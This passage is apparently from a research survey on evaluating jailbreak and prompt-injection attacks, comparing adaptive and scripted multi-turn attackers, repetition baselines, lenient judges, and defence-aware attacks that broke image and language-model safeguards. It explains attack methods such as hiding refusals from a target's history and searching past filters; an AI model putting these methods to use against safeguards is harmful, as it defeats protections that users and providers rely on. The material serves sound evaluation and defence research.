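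Judging only the final reply favours an attacker that can stop, while counting a success in any reply favours one that keeps going, because each extra reply is another chance for the attack to succeed and for the judge to make a mistake. The script always has seven replies judged, while SEMA-Auto averages 3.7 on HarmBench and 2.7 on AdvBench. Cutting both attackers to three turns equalises the number of replies but disadvantages the script, which was planned for seven.

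When estimating misuse, judging every reply comes closer to measuring the harm than judging only the final one, provided that the tester also reports how many replies the judge read. A person who pastes in a script can scroll up to a useful reply even if the chatbot later refuses. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a later refusal can't take back an earlier answer, but they prefer to judge the final reply. They argue that an attacker with unlimited turns would eventually succeed by chance, and that success on any of ten turns is more like success in ten attempts than in one. They also think an attacker should know when it has succeeded. These are good reasons when the aim is to rank attack methods. Li and colleagues count a success at any turn, but only within a stated maximum number of turns.

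### Rerunning an attack that worked

Replaying an adaptive attacker's messages as a fixed script is another way to measure how much the attacker gains from reading the target's replies. If the attack depended on reacting closely to particular replies, it should fail when the target gives different ones. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran this kind of test in October, using successful conversations of up to five turns from two adaptive attackers, X-Teaming and TROJail. They kept only the attacker's last few messages from each conversation, sent them unchanged in a fresh conversation and let the target write new replies. They then looked for the shortest run of final messages that scored about as high as the original conversation.

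On average, about half of the messages in a successful attack were enough. In two-message attacks, the last message alone was enough in slightly more than half of X-Teaming's successes and nearly two-thirds of TROJail's. For longer attacks, the average share of messages needed was between 50% and 60%, and it was 51% in a larger sample of 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming. In one five-turn example with a top score of 5, the last message alone scored 4 and the last two together scored 5.

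The averages measure how much of the conversation was necessary in cases where some rerun worked, so they don't show that half of the successes survive a rerun. If no set of messages recovered the original score, Wei and colleagues left the case undefined, and they don't report how often that happened. A five-message attack also gets up to five reruns of different lengths, and since the target's replies vary, a short version may pass by luck. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeating the reruns would make the measurement more reliable.

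He and colleagues reached a similar figure by a different method. They removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations, left the others in place and asked the target for a new final reply. The attack still succeeded after 52.9% of these removals. An attacker might still be unable to drop half of the exchanges at once, because two of them may serve the same purpose and the attack may need one of the two.

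Both results suggest that much of an adaptive attack, once found, works without further adaptation. They don't show that the attacker could have found it without reading the replies. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have learned from the discarded messages what to ask later, such as the revealing question in the ten-state example.

Keeping old messages can even make an attacker less successful. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues gave X-Teaming five more turns after a failed five-turn attack. When it continued from the whole failed conversation, its success rate rose by 8.8 points on average across six targets. When it went back to its highest-scoring point and kept all the earlier history, the gain was 10.5 points. When it kept only enough of that history to recover the same score, the gain was 17.4 points. Shortening the history didn't increase the total number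 of calls to the target, because the attacks that followed finished sooner. For a second attacker, ActorBreaker, shortening the history also increased success, but the total number of calls rose from about 6 to between 8 and 9 per request.

### What remembering a refusal is worth

After a message fails, the conversation the target sees includes its own refusal, and the attacker has learned what to avoid. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive attacker that hides the failure from the target but still learns from it. When a message fails to raise the score from an in-loop judge, the attacker deletes that exchange from the target's view of the conversation and keeps a short note of what it tried and why it failed. The deletion is possible through a programming interface because the customer supplies the conversation history with each request.

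The researchers compared four versions of the attacker to find out which part mattered, limiting each to 20 target queries per run. They counted a success if any of five runs worked, and averaged the results over two pairings of a request list with a target.

| Version | Failed exchanges deleted from the target's view | Attacker remembers why they failed | Success within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
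| Full method, with a compact summary | Yes | Yes | 51.1% |
| Full conversation plus the judge's explanations | Yes | Yes | 48.3% |
| Full conversation without the failed exchanges | Yes | No | 36.1% |
| Compact summary, no deletion | No | Yes | 35.6% |

The second and third versions differ only in whether the attacker receives the judge's explanation of each failure. Receiving it added 12.2 points with the same number of queries, which makes this one of the closest available tests of what an attacker gains from feedback. But even the version with no memory of its failures reads the replies it keeps, so it isn't following a fixed script. Memory also didn't help much unless the attacker could hide the refusal from the target. The version with a full memory that left the refusals in place did no better than the one with no memory of them.

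The evidence is limited. The ablation covered only GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, both old models by late 2026. Judging by the reported percentages, one of the lists has just 15 tasks. The average gives both lists equal weight, so one task on the shorter list changes it by more than 3 percentage points.

A smaller attacker model with good notes can outperform a more capable one without them. On HarmBench, Novikova and colleagues' smaller attacker model succeeded against GPT-4o on 36.7% of requests within five runs, while the best earlier method with the larger model reached 15.6%. The attacker seems to have needed fairly crude feedback, mainly whether the target had begun to engage with the request. Once the in-loop judge scored a reply above the bottom fifth of its risk scale, later success on HarmBench became two to five times as likely, but higher scores added little.

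The effect of a refusal also depends on the target model. In He and colleagues' experiments, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could recover from a refusal in the first two of five turns, but attacks on GPT-oss-20B rarely did. In a normal chat, where the refusal stays in the conversation history, a script that draws an early refusal from GPT-oss-20B has probably already failed, however good its remaining messages are.

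### Differences the comparisons don't control

SEMA and SEMA-Auto differ in their base models as well as in their access to the replies. SEMA's attacker is built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and SEMA-Auto's on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A version of SEMA-Auto built on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 74.7% on AdvBench, almost the same as SEMA's 74.5%. Reading the replies may make up for a smaller model, or the better base model may have produced much of the headline gap. The published results don't show which, because Feng and colleagues did not train both attackers on the same base model for this comparison.

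The training signals also differed, since GPT-4.1-mini scored the practice conversations for SEMA and the larger GPT-4.1 scored them for SEMA-Auto. In the first training stage, SEMA learned only to write scripts in a usable format, whereas SEMA-Auto also learned from conversations marked with the right moment to stop. For SEMA-Auto's second stage, the researchers chose the weight on the stopping decision separately for different base models. In testing, SEMA-Auto could use up to ten turns and SEMA only seven. SEMA-Auto usually stopped much earlier, but its failed attacks on HarmBench mostly ran to the limit, so some of its successes may have come after the seventh turn, when SEMA's script had to end. Zhang and colleagues warn that such differences in budget can be mistaken for differences in attack quality.

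SEMA-Auto also uses the replies to decide what to write and when to stop. Judging every reply removes part of the benefit of stopping, but it favors the script because its conversations are longer. To separate the effects of the two uses, a tester could run the trained SEMA-Auto attacker once with access only to whether it had succeeded and once with access to the full replies. A third run with no feedback would stand in for the script. The same model, with the same training, would write the messages in all three runs.

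## How much of the adaptive advantage is extra attempts or lenient scoring?

An adaptive attacker usually gets several more tries if its first message fails. Its higher success rate may come from reading the replies or from the extra tries, which a script could also have been given. More replies also mean more chances for the judge to mistake a failure for a success. When testers have controlled for these effects, the adaptive attacker's lead has sometimes disappeared and sometimes remained.

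### What repetition alone can do

If each of *T* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. For example, if a chatbot refuses a message 98% of the time and someone sends it 50 times, the chatbot will answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The formula applies to one request at a time. Using the average rate for a whole list overestimates success because some requests are harder than others. If half the requests have a 4% chance per try and the other half never succeed, the average is still 2%, but 50 tries each succeed on only about 44% of the list.

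The formula is still a useful check on claims about adaptation. *AutoAdv* (2025) describes an attacker that revises its approach after each reply. It reports a success rate of 35% for a single turn and 86% over five turns, and attributes the difference to adaptation. Five independent tries at 35% would reach 88% if every request were equally hard. They would reach less if some requests were harder than others, and would stay at 35% if some requests always succeeded and the rest never did. Based on these two rates alone, reading the replies could add anywhere from zero to about 50 percentage points.

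Repetition alone can also raise the success rate substantially in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. No request succeeded when sent once, but when they sent each one 100 times, 50% succeeded at least once according to a strict judge, and about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

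Chu and colleagues reported that the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88% of 160 requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, to a model from the same family and succeeded on 83%, with about as many tries as Chu and colleagues had used. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different judges and Chouldechova and colleagues made the model's wording much more random than usual. Some of the requests are harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

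The spread of *p* across requests matters as well as its average. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of the model's wording, the success rate for one try mostly stayed near 20%, but the rate for 49 tries rose with the randomness. This happened because more requests went from practically no chance of success per try to a small chance, which becomes large over many tries.

### Adapting or starting again

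A stricter baseline repeats the adaptive attacker's first turn instead of the plain request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, while developing monitors that flag requests to Google's Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Their attacker was a language model that rewrote a harmful request. After each try, it received feedback on whether the request had passed the monitor and whether Gemini's answer was harmful, and it could use this history to write the next version.

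The researchers ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests, with up to ten turns per run. To succeed, it had to pass the monitor and get an answer at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The second condition prevented the attacker from succeeding by turning the request into something harmless.

For each request, the researchers measured the share of the 20 runs in which the first turn succeeded. They used the repeat formula to calculate the chance that at least one of *T* fresh first turns would succeed. When they added up the results over the 100 requests, repeated first turns had a higher success rate than the adaptive attacker at every length from two to ten turns.

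Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to improve the attacker's instructions. This raised first-turn success from 20% to 26%, but repetition still did better than adaptation at every length. In another version, the attacker also saw three random successful and failed attacks from other runs. Adaptation then did better, but by a negligible margin, and the researchers used single-turn attacks for their main results.

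Estimating *p* from 20 runs tends to understate how often repeated attempts succeed, so the calculation, if anything, overstated the advantage of adapting. For example, a request with a 2% chance of success per try has about a two-in-three chance of failing in all 20 first turns. The formula then puts its chance of success at zero, however many tries the attacker gets.

The result may not apply to other adaptive attackers. The attacker in this experiment followed written instructions and had no training in using feedback. It seems to have refined a single request each time, rather than holding a conversation in which it could ask a harmless question first and use the target's answer to decide what to ask next. Its first try also succeeded about 20% of the time, which makes repetition hard to beat, since ten independent tries at that rate have an 89% chance of at least one success. The experiment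 set no penalty for triggering the monitor, whereas a real user who triggered it ten times might lose the account.

### When blind repetition gets nowhere

In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), first tries almost never succeeded. The benchmark covers prompt injection, which differs from chatbot misuse. An AI agent does a job for someone, such as assessing a supplier, while an attacker controls part of the material it reads and tries to make it reach a wrong decision or leak information. Fixed rules check the agent's output. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its own earlier messages, the agent's replies and the checker's feedback, but the agent starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

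Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in a total of 945 contests over 21 tasks. The attackers had succeeded in 0.3% of contests after one round, 3.7% after three, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen. The success rate against each target was between 0% and 1% after one round and between 7.9% and 16.8% after fifteen.

These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything from the replies, because the first-round success rate of 0.3% is based on only three successes. At that rate, 15 independent tries would succeed about 4.7% of the time, less than half as often as the attackers did. But the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, and 15 tries would then succeed about 13% of the time.

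Jain and colleagues compared attackers with and without access to their history on three of the tasks, giving each 15 tries per contest. The attacker with history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while the same attacker without history succeeded in none. The advantage came mostly from Claude Opus 4.6, which won 11 of its 18 contests with history, while GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the agent approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

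This is close to comparing one attacker with and without sight of the replies, but the attacker without history also couldn't see its own earlier messages or the checker's feedback, so it may have sent much the same message 15 times. Someone writing a script would deliberately vary the 15 messages, as in the ten-state example, where the script used ten framings. Jain and colleagues didn't test a script like that, which would have been a stronger attacker than the one without history.

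When the messages from 62 successful attacks were sent again unchanged, three times to each of the three models, they succeeded 67% of the time against the original target and 12% of the time against the other two. Finding the right messages seems to have been the hard part, since blind tries won none of the 36 contests.

Repetition may have done so well against Gemini and so badly here because first-try success rates differed. Repetition depends on the chance of success that the attacker already has, which was 20% for Kramár and colleagues' attacker and about 0.3% for Jain and colleagues'. Feedback can lead an attacker to messages that it would hardly ever write otherwise. But the tasks, targets and attackers differed too, and a low first-try rate doesn't guarantee that feedback will help. Without further training, SEMA-Auto did no better than the script against GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku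 4.5, where successes were also rare.

### Longer conversations are often a different test

Many reports compare a single fixed message with an adaptive conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models both ways. The average success rate was 13.1% for single messages and 64.2% for conversations. The gap varied greatly between models. The rate rose from 22.0% to 92.8% for Mistral Large-2, but only from 15.3% to 25.9% for Google's small Gemma 3-1B-IT.

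Chang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to maintain their safeguards over long conversations. That may be true, but the single-turn and multi-turn tests differed in wording, number of chances and use of replies. The single-turn test sent each model 1,024 isolated prompts, while the multi-turn test let an attacker refine its messages over several turns, using five broad strategies. Seven or eight independent tries at the average single-turn rate would also give an attacker about a 64% chance of success, if all the prompts were equally likely to work. Chang and colleagues note that an attacker could resend the same prompt until it succeeded.

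*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a follow-up on 15 closed models, found that the success rate was 55 percentage points higher in conversations than for single messages on Gemini 3 Pro, but 35 points lower on Amazon's Nova Lite. Extra turns can't hurt the best attacker, who could always send the single message first and stop if it worked, so the drop on Nova Lite must reflect differences in the attacks or the scoring. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal.

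Splitting a text into several messages can change the outcome even if the attacker doesn't adapt. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that prompts with identical content can produce different results depending on how the attacker structures the input. In *M2S* (2025), multi-turn jailbreaks often worked as well or better when combined into one message. The attacker can't react partway through a single message, so these attacks, once found, could succeed without the back-and-forth.

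Another turn in the same conversation also differs from a fresh attempt. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with the same instructions in both conditions succeeded in 57% of 54 contests when the target had no memory of earlier rounds and in 31% when it did. Comparing ten turns in one conversation with ten separate conversations therefore changes the target's memory as well as the attacker's behavior.

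### How a lenient judge inflates the score

If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed replies and its mistakes are independent, then 50 failed replies per request will produce at least one false success for 39.5% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to show that an attack can often appear to succeed even if the target never gives a harmful answer. The calculation uses the repeat formula with the judge's error rate in place of *p*.

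An in-loop judge can make the problem worse. The attacker keeps revising its messages until the judge passes a reply, so it is in effect searching for anything the judge will pass, whether or not it is harmful. If the same judge also computes the final ASR, every false alarm that ends an attack counts as a success. A script may produce just as many replies, but it doesn't steer the target towards replies that the judge wrongly passes.

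Scoring the chosen reply with a different judge helps only if that judge makes different mistakes from the one that picked it. Chouldechova and colleagues had one model both pick the best of many replies and score it, and compared this with having a separate model do the picking. The separate model lowered the ASR only modestly. But the two models were trained the same way, on different data from the same source, so they probably shared many errors.

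A separate final judge can also make an adaptive attacker look weaker than it is. If the in-loop judge accepts a useless reply as a success, the attack stops, and the final judge records a failure on a request where a few more turns might have worked.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an open-loop attack that sent four fixed versions of each request. It scored 96.0% under a rule that counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under a judge that checks whether the reply is specific and convincing. On one of the three targets, 31 of the 50 selected replies only restated the request. The plain requests that they repeated 100 times scored 100% under the same phrase rule.

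Even when scoring rules are exact, the choice of rule changes the success count. Jain and colleagues' 945 contests produced 108 successes under the main rules. The count rose to 152 under a broader rule that included forbidden text anywhere in the output, partly because some agents had repeated text that the attacker supplied. Excluding approvals of code that the agent described as repaired reduced the original 108 to 97.

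### Five attacks under the same limits

Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of budget and judging on five attacks, using HarmBench requests and four targets. Each attack first ran with its own judge and a budget based on its original publication, up to 50 exchanges with the target. The researchers then cut the budget to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three judges agreed. Finally, they applied both restrictions together. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5, in percent.

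| Attack | When it writes its messages | Original budget and judge | Smaller budget | Three judges agree | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | Before the conversation | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | Before the conversation | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | During the conversation | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | Before the conversation | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
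| Crescendo | During the conversation | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

CoA led at first, but three-quarters of its successes disappeared when all three judges had to agree. FITD lost even more to stricter judging and very little to the smaller budget. ActorBreaker lost more to the smaller budget, which prevented it from restarting with a new approach. Crescendo hardly changed, so it rose from last place to second.

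Differences of a few points in these results may be due to chance. On GPT-4o, for example, Crescendo's success rate rose by 5 points when Zhang and colleagues cut its budget.

Under both limits, Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that write their messages during the conversation, took the top two places on all four targets. They averaged 49% and 46%, compared with 33% for CoA, 19% for FITD and 17% for ActorBreaker. This is some evidence that adaptation helps even without extra attempts or lenient scoring. Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks, and replacing Crescendo's method of writing messages hurt performance the most. They suggest that the two leading attacks may make better use of the target's replies.

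However, the other three attacks also react to replies, so they aren't scripts. The attacks' message writers differ in strategy and instructions as well as in how much of the conversation they can see. CoA and FITD also had lenient judges in the attack loop, which could stop an attack at a reply that the other judges would reject, so they may have lost partly because they stopped too early. To isolate the value of seeing the replies, a tester could have Crescendo's message writer plan the entire conversation in advance under the same limits.

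Zhang and colleagues also combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rules for revising messages and deciding when to retry. With budgets controlled, the combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets. This suggests that better use of feedback can raise success without a larger budget. But the final judge was the same kind that guides X-Teaming, so some of the improvement may come from satisfying that kind of judge.

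### What a fair comparison needs

Changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse whether an open-loop or an adaptive attack succeeds more often. On the small model Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed template with an attack that rewrites the request based on earlier attempts. The template got one reply per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rewriting attack got up to 25 replies and succeeded on 64%. When each got at most five replies, the template succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The smaller limit may not explain the whole reversal, since the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, and each figure comes from a single run on 50 requests.

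A fair test gives the open-loop attacker as many replies from the target as the adaptive attacker gets. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unmodified request that many times with the same settings, as well as sending it once. The Gemini and prompt injection experiments point to two more baselines.

| Open-loop baseline with the same number of replies | What the adaptive attacker's lead over it measures |
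|---|---|
| The plain request, repeated | The combined effect of wording, variety and feedback |
| The attacker's first turn, written afresh each time | The benefit of continuing rather than starting again |
| Different messages that the same model plans in advance | The benefit of reading the replies |

The planned messages are the closest match to what a competent script writer would produce, and neither Kramár and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues tested them. Randomness may sometimes provide enough variety without a plan. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's message writer repeatedly with one fixed strategy, it eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's, which used a new strategy for each run.

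The number of replies is only one way to measure an attack's budget. He and colleagues gave each multi-turn attack one attempt of up to five turns and adjusted the single-message attacks to make roughly as many calls to the target. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that testers also count calls to the attacker's own models and judges, along with failed calls and retries. The count should also include calls made while training or tuning an attack on the target.

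Testers can report how success grows with the number of replies instead of choosing a single budget. In the ten-state example, the adaptive attacker is far ahead of the script after two turns and level with it after ten, so a test at only one of those lengths would miss either the early lead or the later tie. The target should also have the same amount of memory for both attackers, whether they use one long conversation or many short ones.

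The same final judge needs to score both attackers, preferably one that didn't guide either attack, and it should read the same number of replies from each. Its error rate may differ between the two attacks, so people should check its decisions separately for each. Nguyen and colleagues add that a judge that is accurate on single replies may still fail when it has to find one success among many, so the check has to cover the whole selection process.

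They also recommend repeating complete runs, to show how much the results vary by chance, and keeping the outcome of every request. Other researchers can then apply the repeat formula to each request separately, as Kramár and colleagues did. Applying it to an average overestimates how much repetition can achieve.

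## What has adversarial machine learning shown about tests with fixed attacks?

Researchers attacked image classifiers for years before they attacked chatbots, and that work provides the longest record of how reliable fixed tests are. An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "truck" or "frog". An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. In three papers published between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-examined 32 defences against such pictures and broke 30 of them at least partly. In a fourth paper, published in 2025, researchers broke twelve defences for language models. All four papers used defence-aware attacks, which this field calls "adaptive" whether or not the attacker reads any replies.

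### Three rounds of broken image defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, all meant to tell altered pictures from ordinary ones. They first used a strong general attack that ignored the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than people had believed. They then designed an attack for each detector, and all ten failed. Five added no protection, three forced the attacker to alter the picture slightly more, and two helped only on simple pictures.

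One detector of altered pictures worked only because of the pictures' borders. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each digit is centred, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. Ordinary attacks changed pixels everywhere, and the detector detected the changes at the border. An attacker who knew this could leave those pixels alone. The detector relied on a quirk of MNIST rather than a general property of altered pictures, and it could not tell altered colour photographs from ordinary ones.

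Another detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended classifier directly, they succeeded every time and had to alter the pictures only about 10% more, on average, than without the defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would push the classifier towards a mistake. The attacker makes the change, recalculates the gradients and repeats. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradients useless, but the classifier remained as easy to fool for anyone who could find effective pixel changes another way. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

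One of the six defenses randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it, so a picture tuned to fool the classifier under one arrangement often failed under the next. Its designers tested it with pictures tuned to a small, fixed set of arrangements, and the classifier still got 32.8% right. They thought that covering many more arrangements would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random arrangements during the attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

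The two defences that performed as claimed both used adversarial training, which means generating altered pictures during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. Their claims were modest. Under attack, one classifier got 47% of pictures right and the other 15%.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test meant to target that specific defence, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all tested this way, and got past every one. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

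A detector called "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to a picture and checks how much the classifier's scores change, on the assumption that altered pictures are more sensitive to noise. Its designers tested it with the averaging method, which produces altered pictures that survive noise. The attack mostly failed because it made the classifier far more confident in the wrong label than it is about ordinary pictures, and the detector picked up on this. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. Detection fell from a claimed 71.4% to 17%, and to zero once they added averaging.

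Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate defence-aware attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Another of the thirteen defences chose labels partly at random and got even some unaltered pictures wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker needed only to send the same picture until the defence made a mistake.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations applied the same approach to language models. The USENIX Security conference accepted the paper for 2026. They tested twelve defences, and the original papers for most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the main success rate against each defence in the new tests.

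| Type of defence | How it works | Defences and new success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting (over 95%), Prompt Sandwiching (over 95%), RPO (98%) |
| Training | Trains the model further on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers (100%), StruQ (100%), MetaSecAlign (96%) |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor (90% or more each), PIGuard (71%) |
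| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel (over 80%), MELON (95%) |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. That accuracy was about the same as with no defence. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

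Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search. Gradient methods, which had dominated work on images, were unreliable for text. The researchers used them only against RPO, with a 96% success rate. These methods can also require many queries. The best-known one, as first published, used 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise one short piece of text.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model wrote an attempt, received the target's output and a score, and tried again, over five rounds. The attack ran 32 of these sessions for each task, and training made the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.

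The third method was an evolutionary search with a limit of 800 queries. It kept a pool of earlier attempts, showed a language model a sample of them with their scores, and asked it for improved versions.

The fourth was a public competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

The evolutionary search gives the clearest comparison with a fixed attack, because Nasr and colleagues ran both on the same prompt injection tasks. The fixed attack was the benchmark's standard template. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the table gives its success rate only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The medians cover only successful searches.

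| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
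| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The zeros for GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed test can be. A designer could have added any of these defences to that model, tested it with the standard template and reported complete protection. But the undefended model would have had the same score, even though the search succeeded against it on 75% of tasks.

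The defences counted as broken differed in how much protection they gave. PIGuard cut the search's success against Gemini from 100% to 71%, and Spotlighting cut it against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Nasr and colleagues report that results varied a lot between runs. Gemini also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, 39% compared with 74% without a defence.

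### People against automated search

The competition and the search overlapped in 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because it counts a scenario as a success for them if any of up to several hundred competitors succeeded, while the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs would help the search considerably.

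The competition also shows that a defence can fail the paper's test and still stop most attempts. On one task, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. With GPT-5 at its low setting, however, the share rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. Competitors earned more points for shorter attacks, so they often kept revising ones that already worked, and these shares therefore don't measure how often first attempts succeed.

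Like cryptographers, Nasr and colleagues ask whether any attacker can get past a defense, and they put no realistic limit on the attacker's computing power. Estimating misuse also requires knowing how many attempts a successful attack takes, because many people may give up before they succeed.

### What passing a fixed test is worth

Passing a test is evidence of robustness only to the extent that robust defences pass more often than weak ones. Suppose robust defences always pass a fixed test and weak ones pass it nine times out of ten. Someone who gave a new defence a 20% chance of being robust should raise that to only about 22% after it passes. Many of the defences in the four papers had looked strong in their designers' tests and then failed, so those tests can't have distinguished robust defences from weak ones very well.

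A designer learns much more when a defence fails a fixed test than when it passes, because one working attack proves that a weakness exists. Fixed tests are therefore useful for rejecting defences, and they are easy to repeat after every update. Most safety benchmarks still use pools of attacks collected beforehand, as Jain and colleagues note.

A fixed test is uninformative mainly because the designer can see the attacks in advance. Some designers train their defence on known attacks or adjust it until those attacks fail, and the defence may then learn to recognise the attacks rather than the harm. Fixed attacks that the designer has never seen would be a better test, but would still miss whatever an attacker might try after studying the defence.

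The published studies don't give a failure rate for defences in general. Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete sample by examining every defence that was presented at one conference and was claimed, without a proof, to withstand an attacker with full access. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, though they reported on every one they chose.

### Knowledge, effort and feedback

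The broken defences don't show how much an attacker gains by reading a chatbot's replies during a conversation. In the image papers, the attacker usually had a complete copy of the classifier, developed the attack on that copy and then submitted one finished picture, so the attack on the real target was open-loop. Nasr and colleagues' attackers read many outputs while searching, but the result was again a single fixed text.

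The new attacks also differed from the fixed ones in several ways at once. The attacker might know how the defence worked, could make hundreds of attempts instead of one, and could learn from each result. Nasr and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge separately only for MELON. With Llama-3.3-70B as the model, the search succeeded on 76% of tasks without information about the defence and on 95% with full details, so most of the success came from searching. For Carlini and Wagner's digit detector, by contrast, attacking the defence directly raised success from almost nothing to 100%.

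The effects of effort and feedback are harder to separate. Against Gemini with Spotlighting, the median successful search took 14 queries. Independent attempts with a 5% chance each would need about the same number, so the count alone can't show that feedback from failed attempts helped. A fair baseline would also need varied messages planned in advance, but the fixed attack used a single template.

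Attackers also got some feedback that was more detailed than a chatbot user would normally get. When searching for ways past a filter, the attacker saw the filter's confidence score and whether it had flagged the attempt. Competitors could see the agent's reasoning and tool use. Someone using a commercial chatbot typically sees only a reply or a refusal, and may not know which safeguard caused the refusal.

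### Several layers at once

Companies usually combine safeguards, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence alone. They say that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but a well-designed set of layers may still be much stronger than any one of its parts. If two safeguards let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then the share that gets past both is

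$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) explains why a tester can't fill in this formula by attacking each safeguard separately. An attacker may beat each filter with a different message without having any message that beats both. Even a correlation measured on identical messages isn't enough, because someone attacking the whole system can search for messages that pass every layer.

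In tests of seven safeguards around two old, small models, combining the results for single safeguards underestimated how often attacks got past the whole set, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. It also underestimated how often the set refused harmless requests: the combined estimate was 60%, but the measured rate was 83%.

One safeguard, a classifier that screens both requests and answers, provided nearly all the protection. Under a genetic search, it cut attack success from 74% to 3%. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Both attacks took the defence into account, so even a low success rate for one such attack can be misleading if another kind of attacker would do better.

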